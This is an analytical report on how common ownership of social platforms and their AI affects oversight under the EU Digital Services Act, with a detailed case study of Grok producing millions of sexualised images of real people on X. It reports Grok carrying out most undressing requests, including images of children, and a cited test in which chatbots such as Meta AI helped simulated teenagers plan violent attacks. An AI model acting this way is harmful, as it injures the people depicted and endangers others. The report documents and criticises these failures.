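# Regulating AI systems built into the social platforms their own developers run

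## What changes when a social platform makes its own AI

Several of the largest social platforms now contain AI systems that their owners developed. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions and makes pictures on X, formerly Twitter. Meta AI does much the same on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Built-in AI is any assistant, image generator or ranking system that works inside a platform. When one company or group controls both the AI model and the platform that distributes it, economists call this vertical integration. A plainer name is common ownership.

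Common ownership of a social platform and an AI system interests regulators because it might remove some independent checks. An independent check is a review of an AI system or its output by someone who does not gain from its launch and who can stop, correct or expose a failure. Common ownership might also concentrate the power to repair a fault in a single company.

### Who can check a chatbot's reply

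Suppose someone posts a claim about the news, and another user tags the platform's chatbot in a reply to ask whether it is true. The platform sends the post and the question to a language model, and the chatbot's account publishes the model's short answer as a public reply. Soon the ranking system is showing the thread to people who follow neither user. If the answer is false, the model wrote the falsehood and the platform spread it, and different people are in a position to catch each failure.

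A social platform can rent its AI model from another company, as Snapchat did when it opened its chatbot, My AI, to all users in 2023. The model came from OpenAI, and Fortune (2023) described the bot as a more restricted version of ChatGPT because it also had to follow Snapchat's own safety guidelines. Both companies' rules therefore applied to every answer. Suppliers commonly reserve the right to suspend a customer who breaks their usage rules, and the customer can also leave. MediaPost's *Snapchat Brings Google Gemini To 'My AI'* reported that Snapchat no longer relied solely on OpenAI.

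Several parties outside these two companies are also involved. Some draw their powers from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms handle illegal content and wider risks to society.

| Who can check | What they can do about a bad reply | What changes if the platform's owner made the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Train the model to refuse, enforce usage rules, cut off access | Belongs to the same owner as the platform |
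| Platform's moderators | Delete or label the reply, switch the chatbot off | Work for the same owner as the model's developers |
| App stores | Reject or remove the app | Remain outside, except where Google runs both store and app |
| Auditors | Review each year whether a very large platform met its DSA duties | Remain outside; the platform chooses and pays them in either case |
| Researchers and journalists | Test the chatbot, measure the spread, publish | Remain outside, but need one company's cooperation for both jobs |
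| Regulators and courts | Demand documents, order changes, impose fines | Remain outside, and face one company where there were two |

The most obvious change is that the AI's supplier and the platform's moderators now report to the same management. Even as separate companies, neither was a perfect independent check, because both gain from launching a chatbot: the supplier earns fees and the platform attracts attention. But each has a reputation that the other can damage, and a supplier such as OpenAI or Google can lose one customer's business and still have its product, whereas a department of the same company can't leave the arrangement in a comparable way.

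If a platform uses an outside supplier's model, researchers who are refused the platform's data can still buy access to the model and test it directly. When the platform makes its own model, the same company controls access to both.

### Who owns what

X has changed hands twice within eleven months, both times within Musk's group of companies. xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft filing for investors. In July, xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). SpaceX, the parent company, is a Texas corporation that applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026).

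Unlike most stock market listings, SpaceX's gives outside shareholders little say in the company. One class of its shares carries ten votes each, and the company warned investors in its draft filing that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of a majority of the board. SpaceX also planned to rely on Nasdaq's exemptions from certain governance rules for companies with a controlling owner. The board could in principle overrule both the model's developers and the platform's managers, but most of its members owe their seats to Musk, who runs both groups.

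xAI released the first Grok in November 2023, well over a year before it acquired X, so for a time X's chatbot formally came from a separate supplier. But Musk controlled both companies, and SpaceX's accounts treat the later mergers as transactions between "entities under common control". A separate company with the same controlling owner provides little independent check, so the dates of the mergers matter less than they seem to. For the same reason, moving the AI business into its own subsidiary would probably do little to fix the problem.

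Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops Meta AI in-house. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Google, part of Alphabet, owns YouTube and develops the Gemini models. Its Irish subsidiary is responsible for the group's largest services in the EU, and Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers them together. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built the app's ranking system and develops general-purpose models and a chatbot, Doubao. A joint venture has run TikTok in the United States since January 2026, and ByteDance keeps a minority stake in the venture.

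### Assistants, generators and ranking systems

Companies build AI into their platforms as assistants, generators and ranking systems, and checks work differently on each. An assistant answers users' questions, often in private, as in a WhatsApp chat, where moderators and researchers may never see its mistakes. A mistake in a public reply on X leaves a record. A generator makes pictures, video or text for users to post, and it may harm people who have never used it, as when Grok made sexualised images of real people in the winter of 2025–26. A ranking system picks which posts each user sees, and its faults show up only as patterns across millions of feeds, which hardly anyone outside the company can observe.

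Large platforms built their own ranking systems long before chatbots existed, and few platforms buy them from other companies. Now one group develops both the system that writes a reply and the ranking system that determines how many people will read it.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four levels at which AI can cause large-scale harm: a single widely used model, several models that fail together, models inside platforms, and models inside public institutions. At the platform level, the danger comes from feedback loops and amplification. A biased or harmful output that one user would have seen reaches millions, and the combined risk is probably greater than the sum of the risks from the model and the platform. The paper's examples are Grok on X, AI-enhanced posts on LinkedIn and the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine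 Bing. Someone who tests only the model will therefore miss how its outputs spread, and someone who reviews only the platform may treat the AI as just another feature. A model licensed from another company would create the same feedback loop inside a large platform, but ownership affects who is able and willing to examine the whole loop.

### The case that common ownership weakens the checks

Making its own AI can add to the pressure on a platform to launch new features. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, lost about $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. SpaceX's growth plans include earning more from X and from consumer AI, and it calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI. Delaying a new Grok feature therefore holds back the platform too. The company also presents integration as a way to develop models faster and without "external bottlenecks".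 That passage is about computing capacity, not safety review, but a review by an outside supplier would cause the kind of delay that integration is meant to avoid.

When two companies share a product, each pays for some safety staff, if only to protect itself. Under common ownership, one management sets both safety budgets and can cut both. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The paper compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The team size is startling if correct, but it doesn't show that common ownership was the cause, since a young company in a hurry may neglect safety whoever owns it. Common ownership meant only that no second firm, with its own staff and rules,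 backed up the small team.

Outsiders who want to trace a harmful reply need to know what users asked for, what the model produced and how far the platform spread it. A company that owns both the platform and the model can withhold all of this data, and has a commercial reason to do so. SpaceX describes Grok's "proprietary access" to some 350 million daily posts on X as a competitive advantage, and that advantage shrinks with every outsider who gets the same access. But complaints about poor data access are not limited to platforms that make their own AI. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the first risk assessments and audits that nineteen large platforms and search engines published under the DSA, and found that a continuing lack of data hampered outside analysis across these services.

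### The case that it strengthens them

A platform that rents its model from a supplier can put filters and warnings around it but cannot retrain it. If the model is at fault, the platform has to wait for the supplier to fix it or find another supplier. An integrated company can change the model, the chatbot's instructions, the posting rules and the ranking in the same afternoon. In January 2026, after the outcry over Grok's images, xAI said it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters. But the announcement came after the images had spread, which shows that the power to fix a fault does not guarantee that the company will use it promptly.

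The stronger argument for having one company run both the model and the platform is that it can see how they interact. Under a supply contract, one firm may hold the prompts and the model's inner workings while another holds the data on how content spreads, so neither can see the whole route from request to audience. Hacker and colleagues propose a "reciprocal risk analysis", which requires that view. Risk assessments of the platform and the AI must each account for the other, and somebody must look for dangers that arise only when the two are combined. Only an integrated company could do this without asking anyone's permission. Their paper therefore gives a reason to want one company in charge of both, even though it also describes the danger of joining them.

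Common ownership also gives regulators a single corporate group to pursue. When a platform rents a model from a supplier and the model causes harm, each company can blame the other, and a regulator has to work out who was at fault before it can order anything. With Grok on X, both the platform and the model belong to one large group. In its public filing, SpaceX warned investors about investigations into allegations that Grok created non-consensual explicit images, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. The company added that it could lose access to certain markets as a result of such inquiries. Satter and colleagues noted, though, that it was unclear whether a regulator could shut all of SpaceX out of a market or only xAI. If only xAI, regulators would have less leverage than the group's size suggests.

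### What evidence would tell the two apart

If common ownership weakens the checks, AI built by a platform's own corporate group should reach users after less testing, do worse on the same prompts, and keep its faults until someone outside the company complains. If common ownership strengthens them, integrated companies should fix faults sooner after the first report and be able to show that they traced harmful outputs from prompt to audience. Testing either hypothesis requires a comparison with otherwise similar platforms that buy their models from outside developers.

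Snapchat is the obvious platform to compare with those that make their own AI, because it uses other companies' models but has the same duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its owner, Snap, publishes the yearly risk assessments and independent audits required by the DSA. Google supplies Gemini to Snapchat and also builds it into its own services. Someone able to compare the conditions Google sets for Snap with those it sets for itself would learn a good deal about how useful a supplier's check is.

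In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN on a test that comes close to this. They posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings, and put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots, as Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes. Meta AI assisted in 97 percent of responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half. ChatGPT and Gemini both helped more often than they refused, although their makers are the firms that have supplied My AI.

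That may count in favor of the second layer of rules, but Snapchat wrote that layer itself, and Meta could write one just as strict for its own model. My AI may also have run on different versions of the models. Perplexity, an AI search company with no social platform, did worst, at 100 percent, so a chatbot can fail this badly without common ownership. The testers also left out Grok, the case people most want to know about.

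Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, has reviewed both kinds of chatbot. Its review *Grok and @grok on X* found that Grok had minimal means of telling whether a user was a teenager and handled mental health dangerously. Its review of My AI credited Snap with time-outs for abusive users and controls that let parents limit a teenager's access, but objected that the bot presents itself as a virtual friend. My AI, which runs on a rented model, does better in this comparison, but that may simply be because Snap, with its young audience, takes more care over teenagers than xAI does.

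Platforms that make their own AI differ less from those that don't in how open they are to outsiders. AI Forensics' *Snapchat's DSA Ad Transparency* (2026) reports that Snapchat's public archive of advertisements, which the DSA requires, was unavailable 99.7 percent of the time during an investigation in April. Snap's engineers worked on the fault after the researchers showed it to them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's work on risks to minors found broadly consistent approaches at Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snap, three of which belong to groups that develop their own models. All four already collect and analyse the data that would show whether their safety measures work, but they rarely publish it. Comparable figures for built-in AI, such as the time from first complaint to repair, would have to come from the same companies.

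## Risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires the largest platforms to produce some of the evidence that outsiders lack. A platform must assess its own risks and act on what it finds. An audit firm then checks its compliance, regulators and researchers can demand data, and the public eventually receives the reports with confidential parts removed. These duties are the same whoever made the platform's AI, but whether they cover a built-in chatbot or image generator depends on a few phrases that lawmakers left undefined.

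### Designation

The strictest duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. In the text that the Council of the EU published, Article 33 sets the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. People who only look at a page count as users. The Commission can use the company's own figures or other information, but if it uses other information, the company has ten working days to respond. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission ends the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

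The Commission counts the users of each service separately. A chatbot inside a designated platform needs no minimum audience of its own to fall under the strictest duties, provided it counts as part of the platform or one of its related systems. A stand-alone chatbot has to reach 45 million users by itself. Grok runs inside X and also has its own app and website, so those duties can apply to the model within X but not in the separate app or website.

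OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. A chatbot built into a designated platform can come under the same duties on the day it launches, and so face outside scrutiny sooner than a standalone one, whether the platform owns the model or rents it.

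### Part chatbot, part search engine, part platform

One difficulty with ChatGPT was classifying it under the DSA. A search engine, as the DSA defines it, lets people search, in principle, all websites. An online platform stores information at a user's request and also spreads it to the public. Six months before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of the two.

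Lorente and Gardhouse's case for calling ChatGPT a search engine is strongest when it draws on outside search providers and returns a summary with links, since the legal definition allows results in any format. They argue that ChatGPT still meets the same need for information when it answers only from what it learned in training. That is harder to reconcile with the law, which counts a search engine's users as people who see *indexed* information, because a trained model has no index in the ordinary sense. They reply that excluding such answers would put technical form above function.

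Lorente and Gardhouse base the platform half of their argument on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Users can publish these for any registered user to find, much as they would publish a video. Ordinary prompts don't qualify, because OpenAI stores them but does not show them to the public. Hacker, Engel and Mauer objected in 2023 that hosting is the wrong category for a language model, since the model, not the user, writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse answer that users do supply the prompts and custom instructions, and that much of the risk begins there.

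The Commission chose to classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, according to *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026). But many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure that it uses search for 46 percent of queries.

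It is unclear how far the new duties extend to ChatGPT's functions beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation does not appear to separate these functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They suggest that the chat function may count as a "related system" of the search engine, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. The term "related system" also matters for chatbots on social platforms.

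### What counts as a related system

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a designated company to assess any systemic risks that its service creates, whether through faults in how the company built it or through its everyday operation. The assessment must also cover the service's "related systems, including algorithmic systems", and the way people use the service. The law lists four groups of risk:

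- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, children's rights and media pluralism
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being

The company must consider how its ranking, moderation, advertising, terms of use, data practices and "any other relevant algorithmic system" affect these risks. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and keep the supporting documents for three years.

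The DSA does not define "related system". Hacker and colleagues call it a central question of interpretation whether the assessment covers the whole platform, particular ranking systems, the advertising systems or a wider digital ecosystem. But the company has little room to argue that the assessment excludes a chatbot that answers in public threads. The chatbot is arguably part of the service's design, and if it isn't, it is an algorithmic system closely connected to the service. Users who post the chatbot's output are also using the service.

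The European Commission took a similar view in its rules for DSA audits, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which date from October 2023, the month before xAI released the first Grok. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, gives "chat functionalities" built on large language models as an example of what an auditor may have to examine. A recital in a secondary regulation can't widen the DSA itself, but it would make it awkward for a company to claim surprise.

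The wording also ties a related system to the service, regardless of who owns the system. Snapchat's My AI is as much a related system as Grok, even though Snap licenses the model.

The Act is harder to apply to private use. Someone may ask a built-in generator for a degrading picture of a classmate and never post it, or take medical advice from an assistant inside a messaging app. Nothing has spread on the platform in either case, but the Act's list of risks includes harm to health and dignity. If the Commission has designated only the public part of a service, a regulator would have to show that an assistant in the private part is related to the public part.

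It is also uncertain how far back into the model's development the assessment must go. Vermeulen and Lemoine favour a broad view, because choices from training data to the ranking of outputs affect the information millions of people receive. Training the AI on users' posts is also one of the platform's data practices, which Article 34 expressly covers. A company could reply that the assessment need only be specific to the service and proportionate to its risks, and that other laws govern a model's training. A platform that develops its own model at least has the information for a broad assessment, which a platform using another company's model may lack.

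### Functionalities with a critical impact

The DSA requires an ad hoc risk assessment before a platform deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on its risks, because a yearly assessment would miss most of the time a feature is in use if the company launches it in spring and rebuilds it by autumn.

An image generator is clearly a functionality. It is less clear whether the word covers a new model behind an old chatbot, or new instructions that make the chatbot more willing to discuss sex or violence. Users would see the same button but might get very different answers. A reading that follows the law's purpose would include such changes, though a company could object that it has deployed nothing new. An integrated company can also make these changes without telling any supplier.

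The Act doesn't define "critical" either. Its recitals suggest judging risks in general by how probable and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, and how hard it would be to undo. A tool that undresses people in photographs rates as high-risk on most of these measures, since victims can rarely get every copy removed and gender-based violence is on the statutory list. A tool that shortens long posts would usually fall below the threshold, but it might meet it in the week before an election.

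The feature must affect "the risks identified pursuant to this Article", which a company might take to mean only the risks in its own last report. On that reading, a careless yearly assessment would reduce the company's later duties. A court would probably reject this reading, because Article 34 already obliges the company to identify its risks diligently.

The platform makes the first judgment on all these points. It does not need the Commission's approval to launch the feature, and Article 34 sets no waiting period between the assessment and the launch.

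### Mitigation

Article 35 requires the platform to respond to the risks it has found with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The options it lists that are relevant to built-in AI include redesigning the feature, testing and adapting the algorithm, strengthening internal supervision and marking realistic fakes prominently. Marking alone is a weak remedy for sexual images, because letting viewers know that a picture is fake does little for the person in it.

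The company chooses among these measures and, under the recitals, should consider its economic capacity and the effect on free expression. Companies that own both the platform and the AI model should be held to a higher standard. X and Meta can have their own models retrained, so they cannot claim that a filter is the most they can reasonably add.

The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, publishes a yearly report on the most common risks and the best ways to reduce them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes the first report as largely a descriptive compilation and finds weaknesses in how the Board used and documented its sources. These problems matter for audits because the Board's reports are one of the few outside standards available to auditors.

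### The yearly audit

Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year. The platform selects the audit firm, signs a contract with it and pays the bill. Several rules are meant to keep the firm independent all the same:

- In the 12 months before the audit, the firm must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
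- It may not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.
- The platform may not influence its methods, its tests or its choice of samples.

The conflict rules extend to any legal person connected to the platform's provider. A firm that had recently advised xAI on Grok's safety controls would therefore have trouble qualifying as X's auditor. A model supplier such as OpenAI is not normally connected to its customer in this way, so on this point the rules are stricter for an integrated group. But the firm that audits the company's accounts may also take on the DSA audit. An auditor may keep the same client for as long as ten years, and the rules do not stop a platform from switching to a more agreeable firm after a harsh report.

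The auditor has to reach "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. Auditors in other fields also offer limited assurance, a weaker form in which they report only that they noticed nothing wrong. During the Commission's consultation, some audit firms and platforms warned that reasonable assurance would be difficult to reach, especially in the first audit, but the Commission kept the requirement. An auditor who can't reach that level on some point has to explain why.

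Some platforms also asked for an audit of their compliance at a single point in time. The Commission refused this as well. The audit covers the whole period since the last one, and the auditor must record a breach even if it lasted only a few weeks. This is important for AI features that change quickly, because the audit must still record a chatbot's breach after the platform has fixed it.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. The platform may decline a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures. A negative opinion carries no penalty by itself, but the Commission receives it and can use it as evidence.

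### What an auditor can say about a missing risk

An auditor can object if a platform's risk assessment doesn't mention its new image generator. The audit regulation requires auditors to examine whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether it correctly identified the functionalities that needed an ad hoc assessment. An auditor who finds that the generator needed one can reach a negative conclusion on Article 34, which makes the whole opinion negative.

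The auditor judges compliance and is not required by the regulation to produce a substitute risk assessment. The auditor might report that the platform ignored a serious danger and recommend that it investigate, but say little about how large the danger is. By the time of the report, the feature may have been running for months.

Some omissions are also much easier to find than others. Any user can see that a platform has an image generator, but it takes more work to discover that company engineers had seen it produce illegal pictures in internal tests. Auditors have a right to the necessary data, staff and testing environments, and they may test the system with hostile prompts. But the regulation requires them to run direct tests of compliance with Article 34 only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. Those doubts may come from their own scepticism or from outside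 warnings, including the Board's reports. If those reports merely compile what platforms have told the Board, an auditor will learn little from them about a risk that every platform left out.

The weakest point of the audit is its standard, because the criteria start from benchmarks that the platform supplies. For example, a platform's internal rule might require an ad hoc assessment only for features that will reach at least a quarter of its users. The platform could then release a generator only to paying subscribers, skip the assessment, and still follow its rule. If an auditor finds that a platform meets its own benchmark but considers the benchmark poor, the regulation points to an opinion of "positive with comments".

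Yet the regulation also requires auditors to decide whether the platform identified critical features *correctly*, which seems to require an independent judgment. Firms could rely on either provision, with the more cautious ones choosing the first. Audit firms warned the Commission about this kind of problem, saying that without benchmarks from platforms or third parties, it would be hard to set criteria, compare results and protect their own independence.

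### Data for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA also gives outside researchers a way to find what a platform and its auditor have missed. They can apply for access to the platform's data through the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform is established. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. If the regulator approves them, it sends the platform a request for the data. *The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* reports that these access rights are widely regarded as pivotal, partly because researchers previously had no legal basis for such requests.

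The platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. The platform can ask only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the researchers' purpose.

A platform can object to a researcher's data request because it doesn't hold the data or because it wants to protect trade secrets, and common ownership affects these objections differently. A platform that rents its model can often say truthfully that the supplier holds the records of how the model behaved in testing. An integrated company will find that harder to argue, though it might try if a sister company keeps the records. Its trade secrets claim may be stronger, because it also uses the platform's data to develop its own AI. However, the recitals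 state that commercial interests should not lead to a refusal to provide data that the research needs.

Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, is already using the procedure to study whether AI Overviews, Google's AI-generated search summaries, draw readers away from news sites. A separate rule gives a wider group of researchers, including those at non-profits, access to data that is already public on the platform. That rule would cover Grok's public replies on X but not private conversations with an assistant.

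### Compliance officers, publication and fines

Article 41 requires the company to have a compliance department that is independent of the staff who run the service. Its officers must make sure that the company identifies and reports its risks properly. They also organise and supervise the company's side of the audit, so the same officers who are responsible for a complete risk assessment manage the auditor's contact with the company.

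The head of compliance reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be removed without its approval. This protects them from product managers, but offers little protection from an owner who controls the management body. The head of compliance can warn the management body about a launch but has no power under the DSA to block it, so the role is not an independent check.

Article 42 requires the company to send its risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit documents to the Commission and the national regulator without undue delay after completing them, and to publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. The public version may omit confidential information and details that would endanger users or security, but the company must give the regulators the full text and explain the omissions.

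The Commission enforces all these duties. It can order a company to keep documents and to explain its algorithms. In urgent cases it can impose interim measures before finishing an investigation. It can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach, and up to 1 percent for supplying misleading information. In a large corporate group, the fine depends heavily on which companies' turnover counts. Six percent of the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, would be $192 million, much less than that business's losses.

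### An image editor in December

A hypothetical product launch illustrates how these deadlines work. A platform's DSA duties first applied on 31 August 2023, and its yearly risk assessment and audit report are both due by 31 August. In this example, each audit covers the 12 months up to 31 May, which leaves the auditor time to write the report. On 15 December 2025, the platform adds an AI editor that can alter any photograph in a post.

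If the platform accepts that the editor is likely to have a critical impact, it has to finish an ad hoc assessment before the launch. The Commission should receive the assessment at about the same time, although the deadline for sending it, "without undue delay", is not a fixed number of days. The auditor sees it during the next audit and must report by 31 August 2026, 259 days after the launch. The public may have to wait until 30 November 2026, 350 days after the launch.

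If the platform decides the editor is not critical, the Commission may not see an assessment until the next yearly one, at the end of August 2026. The auditor who reports that month can object that the platform should have made an ad hoc assessment, and the public can read the objection in November. But the yearly assessment that covers the editor arrives after the audited period has closed, so a full review of it may have to wait for the audit report of August 2027.

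| Who | Latest first sight of an assessment if the platform treats the editor as critical | Latest first sight if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | About 15 December 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
| Auditor | 31 August 2026 | 31 August 2027 |
| Public | 30 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 or 30 November 2027 |

The last cell has two dates because Article 42 is unclear about which assessment the platform must publish with which audit. If the platform must publish every completed assessment, the public sees this one in November 2026. If it may withhold each assessment until an auditor has reviewed it, the public waits 715 days.

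The Commission can act on the day after the launch, without waiting for any of these dates. It can ask the platform whether it assessed the editor, and demand the supporting documents.

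## Grok's sexualised images on X, December 2025 to January 2026

X released a real editor of this kind on 29 December 2025, the date given in The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, two weeks after the imaginary one. Anyone with an account could alter a photograph that somebody else had posted by pressing a button or by tagging Grok's public account with a request. If the user tagged Grok, it posted the result in the same thread, where the person in the photograph and everyone following the conversation could see it.

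### From launch to restriction

For months, users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs. In the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin mention a June 2025 post on the subject that drew more than 27 million views. In December, Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, estimated that Grok was making about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*.

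On 31 December Musk shared two pictures that Grok had made, one of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. In their New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Musk's post probably contributed to the increase, but the image editor was only two days old, so the count can't separate the effect of his post from that of the launch. In many of the pictures Grok had put real women, and some children, into underwear, swimwear or sexual poses.

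Musk treated the trend as a joke at first. On 2 January he reposted a picture of a toaster in a bikini, and the next day he answered a meme about the edits with a laughing emoji, as Popular Information's *These companies advertised on X as Grok produced sexualized images of kids* records. The same day, he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X's safety account added that the platform removes such content, suspends the accounts responsible and works with law enforcement. Both statements held users responsible, although Grok's own account had published the pictures. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the platform's history, without mentioning the images.

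X first limited the tool on 8 or 9 January (sources differ), when Grok's account stopped making images for people without a paid subscription. Free users could still use the edit button, or Grok's separate app and website. On 14 January the company announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. This applied to paying users too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The company promised to block such images in Grok's other functions inside X only in countries where they are illegal, and did not list the countries. That evening, reporters from The Verge could still make revealing pictures of a person in the Grok app with a free account.

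Sexualised images did become less common on X. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, had found people in minimal attire in about half of the images it sampled from the last week of December. By 13–14 January the share was below 10 percent, according to its report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Much of that fall came before the announcement late on 14 January, so either the limit to subscribers had worked better than its critics expected or xAI had already begun to change the system.

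The abuse continued at a lower level. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. In about 3 percent of the 50,041 conversations they could examine in which Grok had made an image, it had carried out a request for intimate imagery of a real person. An AI model flagged the candidates and one researcher checked each by hand. The team could not verify consent, but the user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases. The 3 percent isn't comparable with the much higher January figures, which count any image of someone in revealing clothes, whatever the user had asked for.

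### Two counts

The most cited figures come from Conger and colleagues and from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Both published their figures on 22 January, but they measured different things.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January (9 days) | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) |
| Images Grok posted | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
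| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexual images of women | Photorealistic images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids |
| Share | At least 41 percent | 65 percent (12,995 images) |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3,002,712 |
| Sampling error | Not stated | About 0.7 percentage points either way, calculated from the sample size |

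Conger and colleagues took the total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They used one AI model to find images containing women and a second to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center also used AI to classify its sample, and people reviewed some of the results, according to *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (MLex, 2026).

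With samples this large, chance matters much less than the definition of a sexualised image and the classifier used to identify them. The Center did not look at the original photographs or users' prompts, so it could not tell which images were edits of real photographs, which of those photographs were already sexual, or whether the people in them had agreed. The count would include a beach holiday picture that an adult had asked Grok to improve. "Three million sexualised images" is a fair summary of the Center's result, but the figure is not a count of victims.

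The Center's estimate of about 23,000 images of children is based on 101 images, in its sample of 20,000, that it judged to be sexualised images of people "clearly under the age of 18". Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen it. Because the definition includes swimwear, this is not an estimate of how many images were illegal. The Center's count does not contradict Musk's statement on 14 January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child abuse imagery, had already reported topless pictures of girls on the dark web that appeared to come from Grok.

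Other counts support the general scale. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of the images in its sample, and 81 percent of those people presented as women. Multiplying the two gives about 43 percent, close to the Times's 41. Independent researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That rate is equivalent to about 160,000 a day, somewhat below the Times's average of 200,000.

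### Safety staff at xAI and X

xAI's safety staff had the first chance to stop the images. Siddiqui and colleagues drew on internal documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees, some of them anonymous. The report that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025 comes from two of their sources, who contrasted it with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. That team's task was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size doesn't show how many people worked on image abuse. A small group of senior leaders held other key safety responsibilities, and three of them announced their departures in early December, just before the editor's launch.

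xAI had also changed what it taught the model, according to former staff. The people who label Grok's outputs for training had at first skipped sexual material, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 the company had dropped that rule. One worker on the image generator told the Post that requests to undress people had been common since the spring and that Grok complied with about 90 percent of them. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that xAI could have known about the problem more than six months before the launch.

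Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 for repeatedly raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). Another former employee said that many release decisions were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk (*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026 (Fortune, *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*, 2026). His public farewell was friendly and is no evidence of a dispute over safety.

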